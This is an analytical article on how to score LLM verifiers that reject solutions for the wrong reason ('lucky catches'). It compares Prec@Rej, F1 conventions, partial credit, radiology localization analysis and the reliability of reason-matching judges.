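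The mistake comes from using "false positive" for both rejections of correct solutions and lucky catches, which are rejections of flawed solutions for the wrong reason. Counting lucky catches as false positives is defensible if the aim is to measure error-finding, since the verifier did report an error that wasn't there. But the combined total doesn't show how many correct solutions the verifier rejected, which a developer building a filter needs to know.

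### Differences between the prompts

The second conclusion is that the closed-world prompt improved the reasons for rejections as well as increasing their number. Prec@Rej rose over the baseline by 2.0 points on GPQA and 3.4 on AIME, but these gains amount to very few solutions. Of the 88 wrong solutions the closed-world prompt caught on GPQA, 24 were genuine detections, compared with about 22 expected at the baseline's Prec@Rej. On AIME, the figures were 38 and about 34.

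Each Prec@Rej is based on only 68 to 131 caught solutions, so a standard 95% interval around the difference extends about 14 points either way on GPQA and 11 on AIME. The data are therefore compatible with the closed-world prompt making the reasons better, worse or no different. Even the widest gap, between the closed-world and open-world prompts, is under seven points on both sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard error bars are usually too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

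Two points favor the original reading. All three prompts were tested on the same solutions, so a comparison solution by solution might be more precise than these intervals, though it would need the individual results. The prompts also ranked in the same order on both sets, with closed-world first and open-world last. This is only weak support, because the two orders would agree about one time in six even if the prompts made no difference.

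The number of genuine detections also rose under the closed-world prompt, from 19 to 24 on GPQA and from 30 to 38 on AIME. This may be useful to someone who wants to find more errors. On GPQA, though, the verifier made 17 more rejections in total and only five more genuine detections.

### GPT-5-mini as the judge of reasons

All these figures depend on GPT-5-mini's judgement of what counts as identifying the error. Liu and colleagues call it a reliable judge because it solves over 90% of the problems in both sets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a lower score on GPQA Diamond, 82.3%. It also reports 91.1% on the 2025 AIME, but that is not the set of problems used here. More importantly, solving a problem is a different task from grading someone's explanation of an error.

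Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 on Hard2Verify's olympiad solutions was 81.9% when it judged whole solutions, but only 60.0% when it had to locate the first wrong step. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) compared solving and grading problem by problem. GPT-5 correctly located the first error, or correctly reported none, in 70.5% of solutions to MATH problems it had solved and 24.6% of solutions to those it had failed to solve. Being able to solve a problem therefore helps a model grade solutions to it, but does not guarantee good grading.

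The absolute scores in that study may be unreliable. GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, which is implausibly low for that model. The scoring also required the exact step number, so GPT-4 got no credit on one solution where it correctly described a mistake about the signs of sine and cosine but placed it at step 3 instead of step 2.

More direct checks of model judges have found errors in both directions. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), GPT-5-mini labelled the steps of solutions to the 2024 AIME. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 on 88% of the steps, but marked 19.2% as wrong, compared with Claude's 10.1%. A judge that flags too many errors might accept an objection to a correct step. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was too strict when it judged 908 comments from reviews of scientific papers. It rejected 41 comments that both experts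 considered correct, and approved only 13 that both considered incorrect. If GPT-5-mini was similarly strict with GPT-4o-mini's reasons, some of the "lucky" catches were genuine.

The main result could hold even if GPT-5-mini made a fair number of grading errors. For most of the 75 catches on the GPQA baseline to be genuine, at least 19 of the 56 it judged lucky would have to be genuine, assuming it wrongly credited no others. The comparison between prompts is much more sensitive to such errors. If two of those 56 were genuine, the baseline would overtake the closed-world prompt on GPQA, and four such changes would put it ahead on AIME.

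Mahmud's audit used a more careful check than Liu and colleagues did. It gave two judges from different companies the correct module, the faulty one and the output of the failed simulation, so they did not have to find the fault unaided. A third model settled disagreements, and a person read all 50 explanations that the judges had labelled as false claims and confirmed 48 of the labels. The two judges agreed on 93% of cases, but each rated models from its own company more favourably, by up to nine points. Liu and colleagues used one judge, from the same company as the verifier. They compared a different judge with a human reader on 50 explanations about clinical trials and found moderate agreement, but they report no such check for the self-verification experiment.

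### How much of it was luck

The guessing correction also gives an estimate of the number of genuine detections. It assumes that a verifier finds the error in some wrong solutions and rejects the rest at the same rate as correct solutions. With the baseline prompt on GPQA, GPT-4o-mini rejected 38% of correct solutions and 58% of wrong ones. Under this assumption, it found the error in about a third of the wrong solutions, or 42 of 129, but GPT-5-mini judged only 19 detections to be genuine. On AIME, the rejection rates were 22% and 68%, which imply about 101 genuine detections, compared with the 30 that GPT-5-mini credited.

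GPT-4o-mini rejected wrong solutions more often than a mixture of credited detections and random objections would explain, particularly on AIME. It may have solved some problems again and noticed a different answer, as Verifier C did. GPT-5-mini may have been too strict. Or GPT-4o-mini may have rejected more solutions to hard problems, which were also the ones it more often got wrong. These explanations can't be distinguished from the published counts, and the AIME estimate is rough because there were only 27 correct solutions.

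"Lucky catch" is therefore a somewhat misleading name. A rejection belongs to this group if its stated reason missed the error, but the verdict may still have depended on something relevant. Mahmud avoids part of the problem by using three labels for explanations. A *grounded* explanation names the real defect, a *spurious* one asserts a defect that does not exist, and a *vague* one gives nothing specific. Liu and colleagues' taxonomy combines the last two. Someone who wants to know whether a verifier can locate errors may not care about the difference, but a false objection is a worse sign about its reasoning than a correct verdict with no useful explanation.

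### Reasons written after the verdict

Another objection to treating a stated reason as the basis of a rejection is that the verifier may have written the reason afterwards. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and then a short reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict, worked through the circuit and reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, accepted a module and then correctly explained that the module computed the wrong logical function.

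Mahmud tested the order of the reason and the verdict separately from the instructions, on three models that gave short answers. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict, with no other change, raised their accuracy by eight points on average. Asking them to trace the logic step by step while still giving the verdict first made their answers three times as long and did not improve accuracy.

A correct reason given after the verdict shows that the model can find the error when it has to defend a rejection, but not that it rejected the solution because of that error. The taxonomy can't show whether it did, because it only compares the stated reason with the solution. Liu and colleagues list the verdict before the reasoning when they describe their self-verification experiment, although their prompts for scientific claims ask for the reason first. If GPT-4o-mini did give its verdicts first, some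 of its poor explanations may have been attempts to justify a decision it had already made.

### Stronger verifiers

GPT-4o-mini's low Prec@Rej is not typical of current models. Mahmud audited 1,309 rejections of faulty modules across 12 models and found that 94% named the real defect. Even for GPT-4.1, which rejected 59% of the correct modules, false technical claims invalidated only eight or nine of its 112 rejections of faulty modules. The weakest reviewer, an older open model called Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of all the faulty modules, so its Prec@Rej was a little over one half.

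The models account for only part of the contrast with GPT-4o-mini. The modules were short, between 6 and 134 lines, and each reviewer could compare the code with a written specification. Mahmud's judges also accepted a partial description of the defect, while Liu and colleagues required the exact error. How often a verifier is right for the wrong reason therefore depends on the task and the grading rule as well as the verifier, so Prec@Rej values from different studies are not directly comparable.

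## How a lucky catch should be counted

Two studies can agree on which rejections were lucky and still publish very different scores, because researchers put lucky catches in different cells of the confusion matrix. Some count a lucky catch as a false alarm, like the rejection of a correct solution. Others count it as a missed error, count it as both a false alarm and a missed error, or give it partial credit.

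An example from software security shows why the choice is not obvious. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find vulnerabilities in real code. One function could read past the end of a block of memory because of a faulty call to `strncpy`, a command that copies text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a different command, `sprintf`, and described the faulty call as "good practice".

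### False alarm, miss or partial credit

Liu and colleagues, as described earlier, count a lucky catch as a false alarm.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues count a lucky catch as a miss. They test models on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. A model gives a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 compares that cause with a reference diagnosis. A vulnerable function counts as a true positive only if the model flags it and names the right cause. If the cause is wrong, the function counts as a false negative, just as if the model had called it safe.

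They are more lenient with patched code. When a model flags a patched function, they may still count the case as a true negative if the model's explanation correctly analyzes the patch or raises a concern other than the repaired bug. They argue that such an answer can show a good understanding of the code.

Kong and colleagues give partial credit. Their meta-verifier gives one of four scores to a judgement of a wrong proof:

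- 1 if the verifier found every relevant error and raised no serious false objection.
- 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but missed a smaller one, or added a limited false objection.
- 0.5 if it rejected the proof but its reasons matched the notes poorly.
- 0 if it accepted the proof.

A lucky catch therefore earns 0.5, but so do some rejections with a partly valid reason. A verifier that misses the first fatal error but correctly identifies a later one gets the same score as a verifier whose only objection is false.

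### Marks in the wrong place on X-rays

The same problem arises in radiology, where an observer may correctly call an X-ray abnormal while pointing to healthy tissue. Ordinary ROC analysis still counts this as a true positive. In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, Starr, Metz, Lusted and colleagues (1975) studied a harder task, in which a detection is counted as correct only if the observer also gives the right location. They proposed a model that predicts performance on this task from the ordinary ROC curve, and confirmed it experimentally.

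This approach became known as localization ROC analysis. Chakraborty's online textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm* describes the usual procedure. The observer gives one rating for the whole image and marks the most suspicious place, even if nothing looks suspicious. The mark is a correct localization only if it is near a real lesion. The false-positive rate still comes from the normal images, so a wrong mark on an abnormal image has the same effect as a miss. It lowers the true-positive rate and leaves the false-positive rate unchanged.

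Free-response analysis instead lets the observer mark any number of places. According to Chakraborty's *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis*, Bunch, Hamilton, Sanderson and colleagues first recognized its importance for radiology in a 1978 paper. The paper described several ambiguities in applying ordinary ROC analysis to localization. In a well-known one, an observer misses the lesion and marks healthy tissue on the same image. The two mistakes cancel out, and the image counts as a perfect true positive.

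Free-response analysis records both mistakes. Chakraborty's chapter *Empirical plots* defines one quantity for each:

- False marks per image: the number of marks that are not near a lesion, divided by the number of images, both normal and abnormal.
- Share of lesions found: the number of lesions marked, divided by the number of lesions in all the images.

If the only mark on an abnormal image is in the wrong place, it raises the number of false alarms, and the unmarked lesion lowers the fraction of lesions found. By analogy, a lucky catch counts as both a false alarm, for the error the verifier wrongly flagged, and a miss, for the real error it overlooked.

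This method also suits verifiers that raise several objections. Suppose a verifier lists ten errors in a wrong proof and only one is real. Liu and colleagues' taxonomy gives the whole rejection one label, which would probably be "genuine detection" because the verifier did identify an actual error. A free-response score would record one error found and nine false objections. An image can have many marks, so the average number of false marks per image can exceed one, as in Chakraborty's example of 35 false marks on 21 images.

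Another argument for using locations is statistical. Chakraborty writes that crediting an observer who is "right for the wrong reason" adds noise to the measurement, so a study needs more images to detect a difference between two methods. The same should apply to verifiers if lucky catches are mostly due to chance. The argument is weaker for Verifier C in the $50 example, whose rejection gives no location but is based on a correct recalculation.

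### One set of counts, five scores

The baseline GPQA run in GPT-4o-mini's self-verification experiment had 19 genuine detections, 56 lucky catches, 26 false rejections, 54 missed errors and 43 correct acceptances. The table shows five ways to score these 198 verdicts, with rejection as the positive class.

| Treatment of a lucky catch | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (verdict only) | 75/101 = 0.743 | 75/129 = 0.581 | 0.652 |
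| Half a success | 47/101 = 0.465 | 47/129 = 0.364 | 0.409 |
| False alarm | 19/101 = 0.188 | 19/73 = 0.260 | 0.218 |
| Miss | 19/45 = 0.422 | 19/129 = 0.147 | 0.218 |
| False alarm and miss | 19/101 = 0.188 | 19/129 = 0.147 | 0.165 |

The half-success row extends Kong and colleagues' idea to precision, which they don't calculate. Each of the 56 lucky catches earns half a point, for a total of 47 points with the 19 genuine detections. The "miss" row assumes that all 26 false rejections remain false alarms, but some might not under Lu, Zhao and colleagues' lenient rule for patched code.

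The 0.218 that Liu and colleagues report as "macro-F1" is the ordinary F1 for rejections. Macro-F1 normally means the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Averaging the 0.218 with the F1 for acceptances, scored on the verdict alone, would give about 0.37.

### Why two of the F1 scores are equal

Counting lucky catches as false alarms gives the same F1 as counting them as misses, and this is true for any set of counts. Let TP, FP and FN be the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN), so their harmonic mean is

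F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The formula uses only the sum of FP and FN. Let *G* be the number of genuine detections, *L* lucky catches, *R* false rejections and *M* missed errors. If lucky catches are false alarms, FP = *R* + *L* and FN = *M*. If they are misses, FP = *R* and FN = *M* + *L*. Both sums are *L* + *R* + *M*, so in both cases

F1 = 2*G* / (2*G* + *L* + *R* + *M*)

Readers can therefore directly compare F1 scores between two papers that use these different conventions, but not precision or recall. In the example, one paper would report 19% precision and 26% recall, and the other 42% precision and 15% recall.

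This F1 formula also treats a lucky catch the same as a missed error. If GPT-4o-mini had rejected the 54 wrong solutions it accepted, each time with a false objection, it would have had 110 lucky catches and no missed errors, but its F1 would still have been 0.218.

If a lucky catch counts as both a false alarm and a miss, *L* appears twice:

F1 = 2*G* / (2*G* + 2*L* + *R* + *M*)

The verdict-only F1 has the same denominator as the double-counted F1, but its numerator is 2(*G* + *L*) instead of 2*G*. The double-counted F1 is therefore the verdict-only F1 multiplied by *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is Prec@Rej. Precision and recall shrink by the same factor. In the example, the double-counted F1 is 0.652 × 0.253 = 0.165.

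### Faults of each convention

Counting lucky catches only as false alarms distorts recall, which should be the share of wrong solutions in which the verifier found the error. There were 129 wrong solutions, but the denominator is only 73 because the 56 lucky catches count as false positives. If GPT-4o-mini had rejected all 129 but found the error in only 19, its recall would have been 19/19, or 100%.

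The same fault exaggerates the benefit of Liu and colleagues' closed-world prompt. On GPQA, the prompt raised catches by 13 but genuine detections by only five. Recall rises from 26% to 37% when lucky catches count as false alarms, but only from 15% to 19% when all 129 wrong solutions are in the denominator.

Counting lucky catches only as misses has the opposite fault, because it gives recall the right denominator but not precision. GPT-4o-mini rejected 101 solutions, but the calculation uses only 45 of them and gives a precision of 42%. Only 19 of the 101 rejections identified a real error, so the true precision is about 19%.

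Lu, Zhao and colleagues' lenient rule can raise precision further, because it removes some flagged patches from the false positives. The effect may be small, since they found only 14 such cases in a sample of 400 explanations they examined by hand. A developer who wants to know how often a model flags patched code still needs the ordinary false-rejection rate.

Counting a lucky catch as both a false positive and a false negative gives precision and recall their usual meanings. Precision is the share of rejections in which the verifier identified a real error, and recall is the share of wrong solutions whose error it identified. But because each lucky catch is counted twice, the four cells add up to more than the number of solutions. In the example they total 254, which is 56 too many, so the usual formula for accuracy doesn't work.

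The double-counted F1 is also a poor guide for choosing a filter. If GPT-4o-mini had accepted the 56 solutions it rejected for bad reasons, its F1 would have risen from 0.165 to 0.218, even though it would have passed more wrong solutions and the same number of correct ones.

Double counting may also be too harsh on some rejections. In the $50 example, Verifier B missed the error and raised a false objection, while Verifier C failed to locate the error but made no false claim. A scorer could treat these two cases differently by using Mahmud's separate labels for spurious and vague explanations.

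### What half credit rewards

Partial credit rewards a lucky catch for keeping a wrong solution out of the accepted set. It also encourages a verifier to reject a proof that is probably wrong even when it cannot find the error. On Kong and colleagues' scale, such a rejection earns 0.5 if the proof is wrong, and accepting the proof earns 1 if it is correct. Rejection therefore has the higher expected score once the chance that the proof is wrong exceeds two thirds. If lucky catches earned nothing, a verifier could never gain by rejecting a proof without finding the error, however doubtful the proof was. This incentive matters in practice because Kong and colleagues also use the scale as a reward for training their own verifier.

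The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, though, and makes the scores hard to interpret. A verifier that rejected every proof for an irrelevant reason would score 50% on the incorrect proofs, which on its own might look like some skill.

Very different results can also produce the same average. GPT-5.5 earned about 0.75 per rejected wrong proof. It would get that average if it found the first fatal error every time, but always with a small omission or a minor false objection, or if half of its rejections were exact and the other half missed the fatal error. Readers need the number of rejections at each grade to distinguish these cases.

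### What Prec@Rej leaves out

Prec@Rej compares only genuine detections with lucky catches, so it avoids having to count a lucky catch as either a false alarm or a miss. Because it leaves out false rejections, though, it can overstate the share of all rejections that identify a real error. On the GPQA baseline, Prec@Rej is 25.3%, but only 19 of the 101 rejections (18.8%) identify a real error.

Liu and colleagues describe the measure in several ways. One description, the proportion of correct rejections with faithful reasoning, matches the formula. A table note defines a valid rejection as one that identifies the exact error, then calls the measure "precision over valid rejections only", which taken literally would always be 100%.

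Prec@Rej also does not count missed errors. A verifier that rejected one of the 129 wrong solutions for the right reason and accepted the other 128 would score 1.0. GPT-4o-mini could have scored 1.0 by accepting every wrong solution whose error it could not name, but its catch rate would then have fallen from 58% to 15%.

Leaving out the correct solutions does make Prec@Rej independent of how many of them the test contains, which is an advantage over precision across all rejections. If GPT-4o-mini kept the same rates on a set where only 20% of the solutions were wrong, its Prec@Rej would still be 25%, but it would name a real error in only about 7% of all its rejections, because many more of them would be rejections of correct solutions.

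### What a study should publish

A study that publishes all five counts lets readers calculate every score in the table. The counts also show how many solutions each score is based on, which readers need to judge its uncertainty.

Three rates can replace the counts in a short summary. For the GPQA baseline they are:

- Genuine detections per wrong solution: 19/129, or 14.7%.
- Lucky catches per wrong solution: 56/129, or 43.4%.
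- False-rejection rate: 26/69, or 37.7%.

The first two add up to the catch rate of 58.1%, and the remaining 41.9% of wrong solutions are missed errors. The first divided by the catch rate is Prec@Rej. Precision and F1 also require the share of solutions that are wrong, here 129/198, or 65.2%. If *w* is that share, and *g*, *l* and *f* are the three rates in the order above, the share of all rejections that name a real error is

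*wg* / [*w*(*g* + *l*) + (1 − *w*)*f*]

Readers can also substitute the value of *w* they expect in their own use, if the three rates are likely to stay the same there.

A study that keeps each objection and its grade can separate genuine detections from lucky catches and still calculate a verdict-only score. That separation cannot be made later from verdicts alone. Free-response data in radiology are similar. Chakraborty converts them to ordinary ROC data by taking the highest rating on each image, wherever the mark is, but the conversion cannot be reversed because a single rating for an image contains no locations.

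## Whether a stated error can be matched reliably to the real one

Separating genuine detections from lucky catches requires deciding whether the error a verifier states is the error in the solution. This comparison, called reason matching, needs a record of the real error and a rule for what counts as the same error. If the rule is too loose, lucky catches are counted as genuine detections. A genuine detection can also be mistaken for luck when the record omits the error that the verifier found.

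### The earliest wrong step

The simplest way to match a stated error to the real one is to compare step numbers. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Models give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct, so a program can score the answers without reading any explanation. The benchmark uses the earliest error because the status of later steps is debatable. If a solution calculates *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3, the next line may follow correctly from *x* = 2 and still be false.

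Even experts often disagree about which step is the first wrong one. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with doctoral-level training examine each solution, and added a fourth and fifth if those three disagreed. In the final benchmark, the first three annotators had agreed on 96% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 67% of the wrong ones. On the hardest olympiad problems, the figures were 80% and 48%. Some of this gap is expected because annotators who agree that a solution is wrong must also choose the same step. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five annotators gave the same answer. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to locate.

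Sometimes either of two steps could equally well be called the error. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a remainder problem in which the solution misidentifies a repeating pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4. They therefore also accept a step number one away from the annotator's.

Accepting a stated error within one step of the real one makes lucky matches more likely. If the error in an eight-step solution is equally likely to be in any step, a random guess names the exact step 12.5% of the time and comes within one step 34% of the time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reports that random guessing found the exact step in 18% of wrong solutions to grade-school problems and in 10% of the longer wrong solutions to competition problems.

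### A step and an explanation

An older benchmark also scored the explanation. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, gave models 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems and asked for a verdict, the first wrong step and the reason it was wrong. They combined the results into one score:

MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × step accuracy + *w*₃ × reason accuracy

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, summarizes the four cells of the confusion matrix in a number from −1 to 1, where 0 is about as good as guessing. Step accuracy is the share of wrong solutions for which the model names the right step. Reason accuracy is the share for which it also explains the error correctly. Zeng and colleagues weighted the three measures to widen the differences between models' scores, and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the scores they published.

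A grader examines the explanation only if the verdict and the step are both right, so the results show how often a model named the right step but gave the wrong reason. GPT-4-Turbo named the right step in 48.8% of the wrong solutions and also explained the error in 46.3%, so it nearly always understood the mistake when it found the step. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, named the right step in 29.1% but also explained the error in only 15.0%, so it gave the wrong reason about half the time when it found the step. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that checking the step number is a fairly good substitute for checking the explanation when the verifier is strong, and a poor one when it is weak.

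Checking the step first also means that a verifier gets no credit for correctly describing a mistake if it places the mistake one step late, as in the earlier example of GPT-4 and the signs of sine and cosine.

### The right step for the wrong reason

Tang and colleagues found the same problem when they read individual critiques. In one example, a model and the human annotator both marked step 2 of a solution to a handshake problem as wrong. But the model had misunderstood the graph theory, and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. They therefore changed the ProcessBench task so that a model gets credit for finding an error only if it also writes a correction that leads to a valid solution.

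The correction also needs checking, as a variation on the $50 example shows. Suppose Verifier B accepts the first step and rejects the second, giving as its reason that 20% of $50 is $12. It has identified the right step, and its correction subtracts $12 from $60 to get the right answer, $48. But the reason is false, because 20% of $50 is $10. The real mistake was taking 20% of the wrong price. Srivatsa and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which had been given the reference solution. In one case, its "corrected" version kept the student's first error and added false deductions later to reach the known answer.

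The requirement can also exclude genuine detections, since a model may find the error and then fail to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, had an overall balanced F1 of 87.9% in the original ProcessBench results. Under Tang and colleagues' rules, it averaged 65% on the same four problem sets, even with the one-step tolerance. The drop partly reflects how well o1-mini solves problems, and differences in the prompts may also have contributed, so it doesn't show what share of step matches had a false reason.

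### Matching the step, the reason and the text

In Kong and colleagues' meta-verification, the judge compares the verifier's explanations with the experts' notes. An objection matches a known error only if it meets three conditions:

- It points to a step that the experts marked as wrong.
- Its reason agrees in substance with the experts' comment, though the wording may differ.
- The text of the proof supports it.

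The last condition rules out objections to claims that the proof never makes. An objection that fails any of the three conditions normally counts as false.

The second condition would catch the altered Verifier B, whose step number and final answer are both right. But the first condition still depends on the step number, so it can reject a good explanation when an error spans two steps.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) matches errors by their content rather than by step number. GPT-5.5, as the judge, compares the errors a verifier reports with those that expert referees found in the same proof. It first reduces each known error to its "concrete essence", the specific defect on which the error depends, such as a false statement, a missing condition, or a result that holds only almost everywhere but that the proof uses as if it held everywhere. The verifier gets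 credit only if it independently identifies the same defect. This avoids disputes about where an error begins, but it gives the judge more to decide, because two mathematicians might describe the same flawed argument differently, one as a misused theorem and the other as a missing condition of that theorem.

### Proofs with several errors

All these rules are harder to apply when a solution has more than one error. *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark covering several scientific subjects, contains solutions with as many as eight wrong steps and four types of error. A verifier might find some of the errors and miss the rest.

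Kong and colleagues found that model-written proofs often contain small slips before a more serious failure, so the earliest error is not always the one that matters. They therefore asked experts to review the whole proof and distinguish two kinds of error. A *fatal error* invalidates the overall argument, for example by treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A *recoverable error* is a local fault, such as a notation slip or a small missing justification, that a minor correction would fix without changing the main strategy. The experts recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and a written explanation.

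One of their examples is a proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 defines a direction pointing to the right of the curve, then applies a formula that assumes it points to the left. This gives the curvature the wrong sign, but the error is recoverable because the argument depends only on the curvature being constant. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest curve without showing that a shortest curve exists. The proof has shown only that if one exists, it must be a circle. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since every larger whole number is smaller than its own square and so can't be the largest.

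A benchmark that recorded only the earliest error would label step 5. The table shows how some possible objections score under that rule and on Kong and colleagues' four-level scale.

| Verifier's objection | Earliest-step rule | Kong and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 has the wrong sign | Match | 0.5 |
| Step 9 assumes that a shortest curve exists | No match | 0.75 |
| Both of the above | Match | 1 |
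| Step 9 gives the wrong formula for a circle's perimeter (a false objection) | No match | 0.5 |

When a proof contains a harmless slip before the error that makes it fail, the earliest-step rule gives full credit to a verifier that noticed only the slip and none to one that found only the later error. Kong and colleagues' scale sensibly ranks the second verifier higher.

The experts don't have to record errors after the first fatal one, because the proof has already failed by then. A verifier therefore isn't penalized for omitting later errors, and the judge doesn't treat an objection to a later step as false merely because the experts' notes don't mention it. An objection can still count against the verifier if the proof's text doesn't support it.

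It is also unclear whether a proof with only a small slip is wrong. For scoring, Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. The annotation protocol in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) instead has a label, "correct with a non-substantive issue", for proofs with defects that don't affect their validity, such as typographical or notational ones. A verifier that rejects a proof because of a notation slip has therefore found a real error in an incorrect proof under Kong and colleagues' rule, but has rejected a valid proof under the other protocol.

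### Errors missing from the notes

A verifier may find a real error that the annotators missed. Its rejection then looks like a false rejection if they marked the solution as correct, or a lucky rejection if they marked it as wrong because of a different error.

The audit by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, measured the first of these effects. Of the 20 apparent false rejections they sampled from GPT-5, 9 (45%) were justified, though the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from about a quarter to two thirds. If a verifier rejected 10 of 100 proofs marked as correct and 45% of those rejections were justified, its false-rejection rate would be about 6%, not 10%. The weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections were nearly all nonsense, so missing labels would hardly change its false-rejection rate. Incomplete notes therefore matter more as verifiers improve.

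Kong and colleagues reached a very different result with GPT-5.5. They attributed 94 of its 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a standard step that the proof left out. Their notes may well be more complete, since the experts saw several model-written critiques of each proof while annotating it. But their only categories for these rejections were excessive strictness, differences of interpretation and "other", so the classification was not designed to reveal real errors that the experts had missed.

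Labels based on final answers miss many more errors. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions that reached the right answer, and found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The solutions came from open models that are now outdated, so current models may do better. If the Omni-MATH labels had come from an answer key, a perfect verifier would have rejected more than half of the solutions labeled correct. Liu and colleagues' taxonomy would count all of these as false rejections.

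Correct solutions are also sometimes labelled wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Some reference answers were incomplete, and some automatic comparisons had failed to recognize equivalent answers. When a verifier rejects a correct solution that has been labelled wrong, the false rejection looks like a lucky catch, because there is no real error for the verifier's stated reason to match.

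It is less clear how many apparent lucky catches identify a real error. Huang and colleagues audited only rejections of proofs marked as correct. The judge in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* must treat the referees' list of errors as complete, so it can't credit a verifier for finding a real error that they left out. Kong and colleagues' cutoff rule protects a verifier that finds an unlisted error if the error comes after the first fatal one, but not if it comes before. In an audit, experts would have to check whether each unmatched objection to a wrong proof is true.

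Models can help to fill the gaps in the notes. While training their proof verifier, Shao and colleagues ran it several times on each proof to bring possible errors to the attention of human annotators. They later automated the labelling with this procedure:

1. The verifier writes a fixed number of independent analyses of the proof.
2. A model checks whether the problems reported in the lowest-scoring analyses are real.
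3. If enough of those analyses hold up, the proof receives their score.
4. If no analysis reports a real problem, the proof receives full marks.
5. In the remaining cases, they discard the proof or send it to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Repeated checks can find an error that the verifier notices only occasionally, but the procedure will still mark a flawed proof as correct if every analysis misses the flaw.

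Showing model critiques to human annotators has a similar weakness. Kong and colleagues told their experts not to trust the critiques by default, but people may still be more likely to record an error if a model has pointed it out. Evaluation against their notes would then favor verifiers that find the same kinds of error as those models.

### How reliable the judges are

Once experts have written their notes, a judge has to compare them with the verifier's reasons. The judge must accept the notes as true and must not grade the proof again, so it only has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error. This is relatively easy, which helps to explain why Kong and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The same model caught just 39% of the wrong proofs when it acted as a verifier without the notes.

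The 96.7% agreement probably also includes some cases that need no comparison of reasons, since reasons affect the score only when the verifier rejected a wrong proof. If half of the sample were these easier cases and the judge made all its mistakes on the other half, its agreement on that half would be 93.4%. That would still be good, but telling genuine detections from lucky catches depends on the judge's agreement on rejected wrong proofs.

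The moderate agreement that Liu and colleagues found, mentioned earlier, was for a different kind of judge, a language model that scored verifiers' reasoning about scientific claims on four qualities:

- whether the verifier listed everything the claim asserted;
- whether it checked the less prominent parts;
- whether it rejected claims that went beyond the evidence;
- whether its verdict followed from the gaps it had found.

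A person scored 50 of the same pieces of reasoning without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the person's scores and the judge's was 0.43 for reasoning that led to a correct verdict and 0.53 for reasoning that led to an incorrect one. A rank correlation of 1 means two graders put the items in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

These figures can't be compared directly with 96.7%, because both the tasks and the measures differ. Kong and colleagues' judge had a description of the real error and chose among four grades, while Liu and colleagues' judge assessed how thorough the reasoning was, with no expert notes to compare it with. Thoroughness is a matter of degree, so two careful readers may disagree about it. A verifier can also check every part of a claim and still misjudge one of them, so thorough reasoning doesn't guarantee that it found the error.

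The choice of measure also makes the second judge look worse. Most of the scores fell between 75 and 90 out of 100, so a difference of a few points could change an item's rank considerably, and two graders could give similar scores but still have a low rank correlation. The sample was also small. Liu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.47, and even if that were based on all 50 items, its 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7.

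Neither result shows how reliable GPT-5-mini was as the judge in the self-verification experiment. It was asked a question closer to the one in Kong and colleagues' study, but Liu and colleagues mention no expert notes on the errors, so GPT-5-mini apparently had to find each real error itself before comparing it with the stated one.

A correct solution would not fully replace such notes. Srivatsa and colleagues asked six models from 2024 to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, with and without a reference solution. The reference raised the accuracy of the best model, Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro, from 55% to 64% on grade-school problems and from 43% to 50% on competition problems. A reference solution often uses a different method from the student's, so the judge can't just look for the first line that differs. When the models first rewrote the reference to follow the student's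 method, five of the six improved further on competition problems and four did on grade-school ones. The exceptions included Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which often wrote faulty corrections.

Human experts don't always describe the same error either. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked programmers to evaluate written arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. The programmers recognized 92% of the flawed arguments as flawed, but their descriptions of the flaw matched another expert's in only 60% of cases. A language model decided which descriptions matched, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

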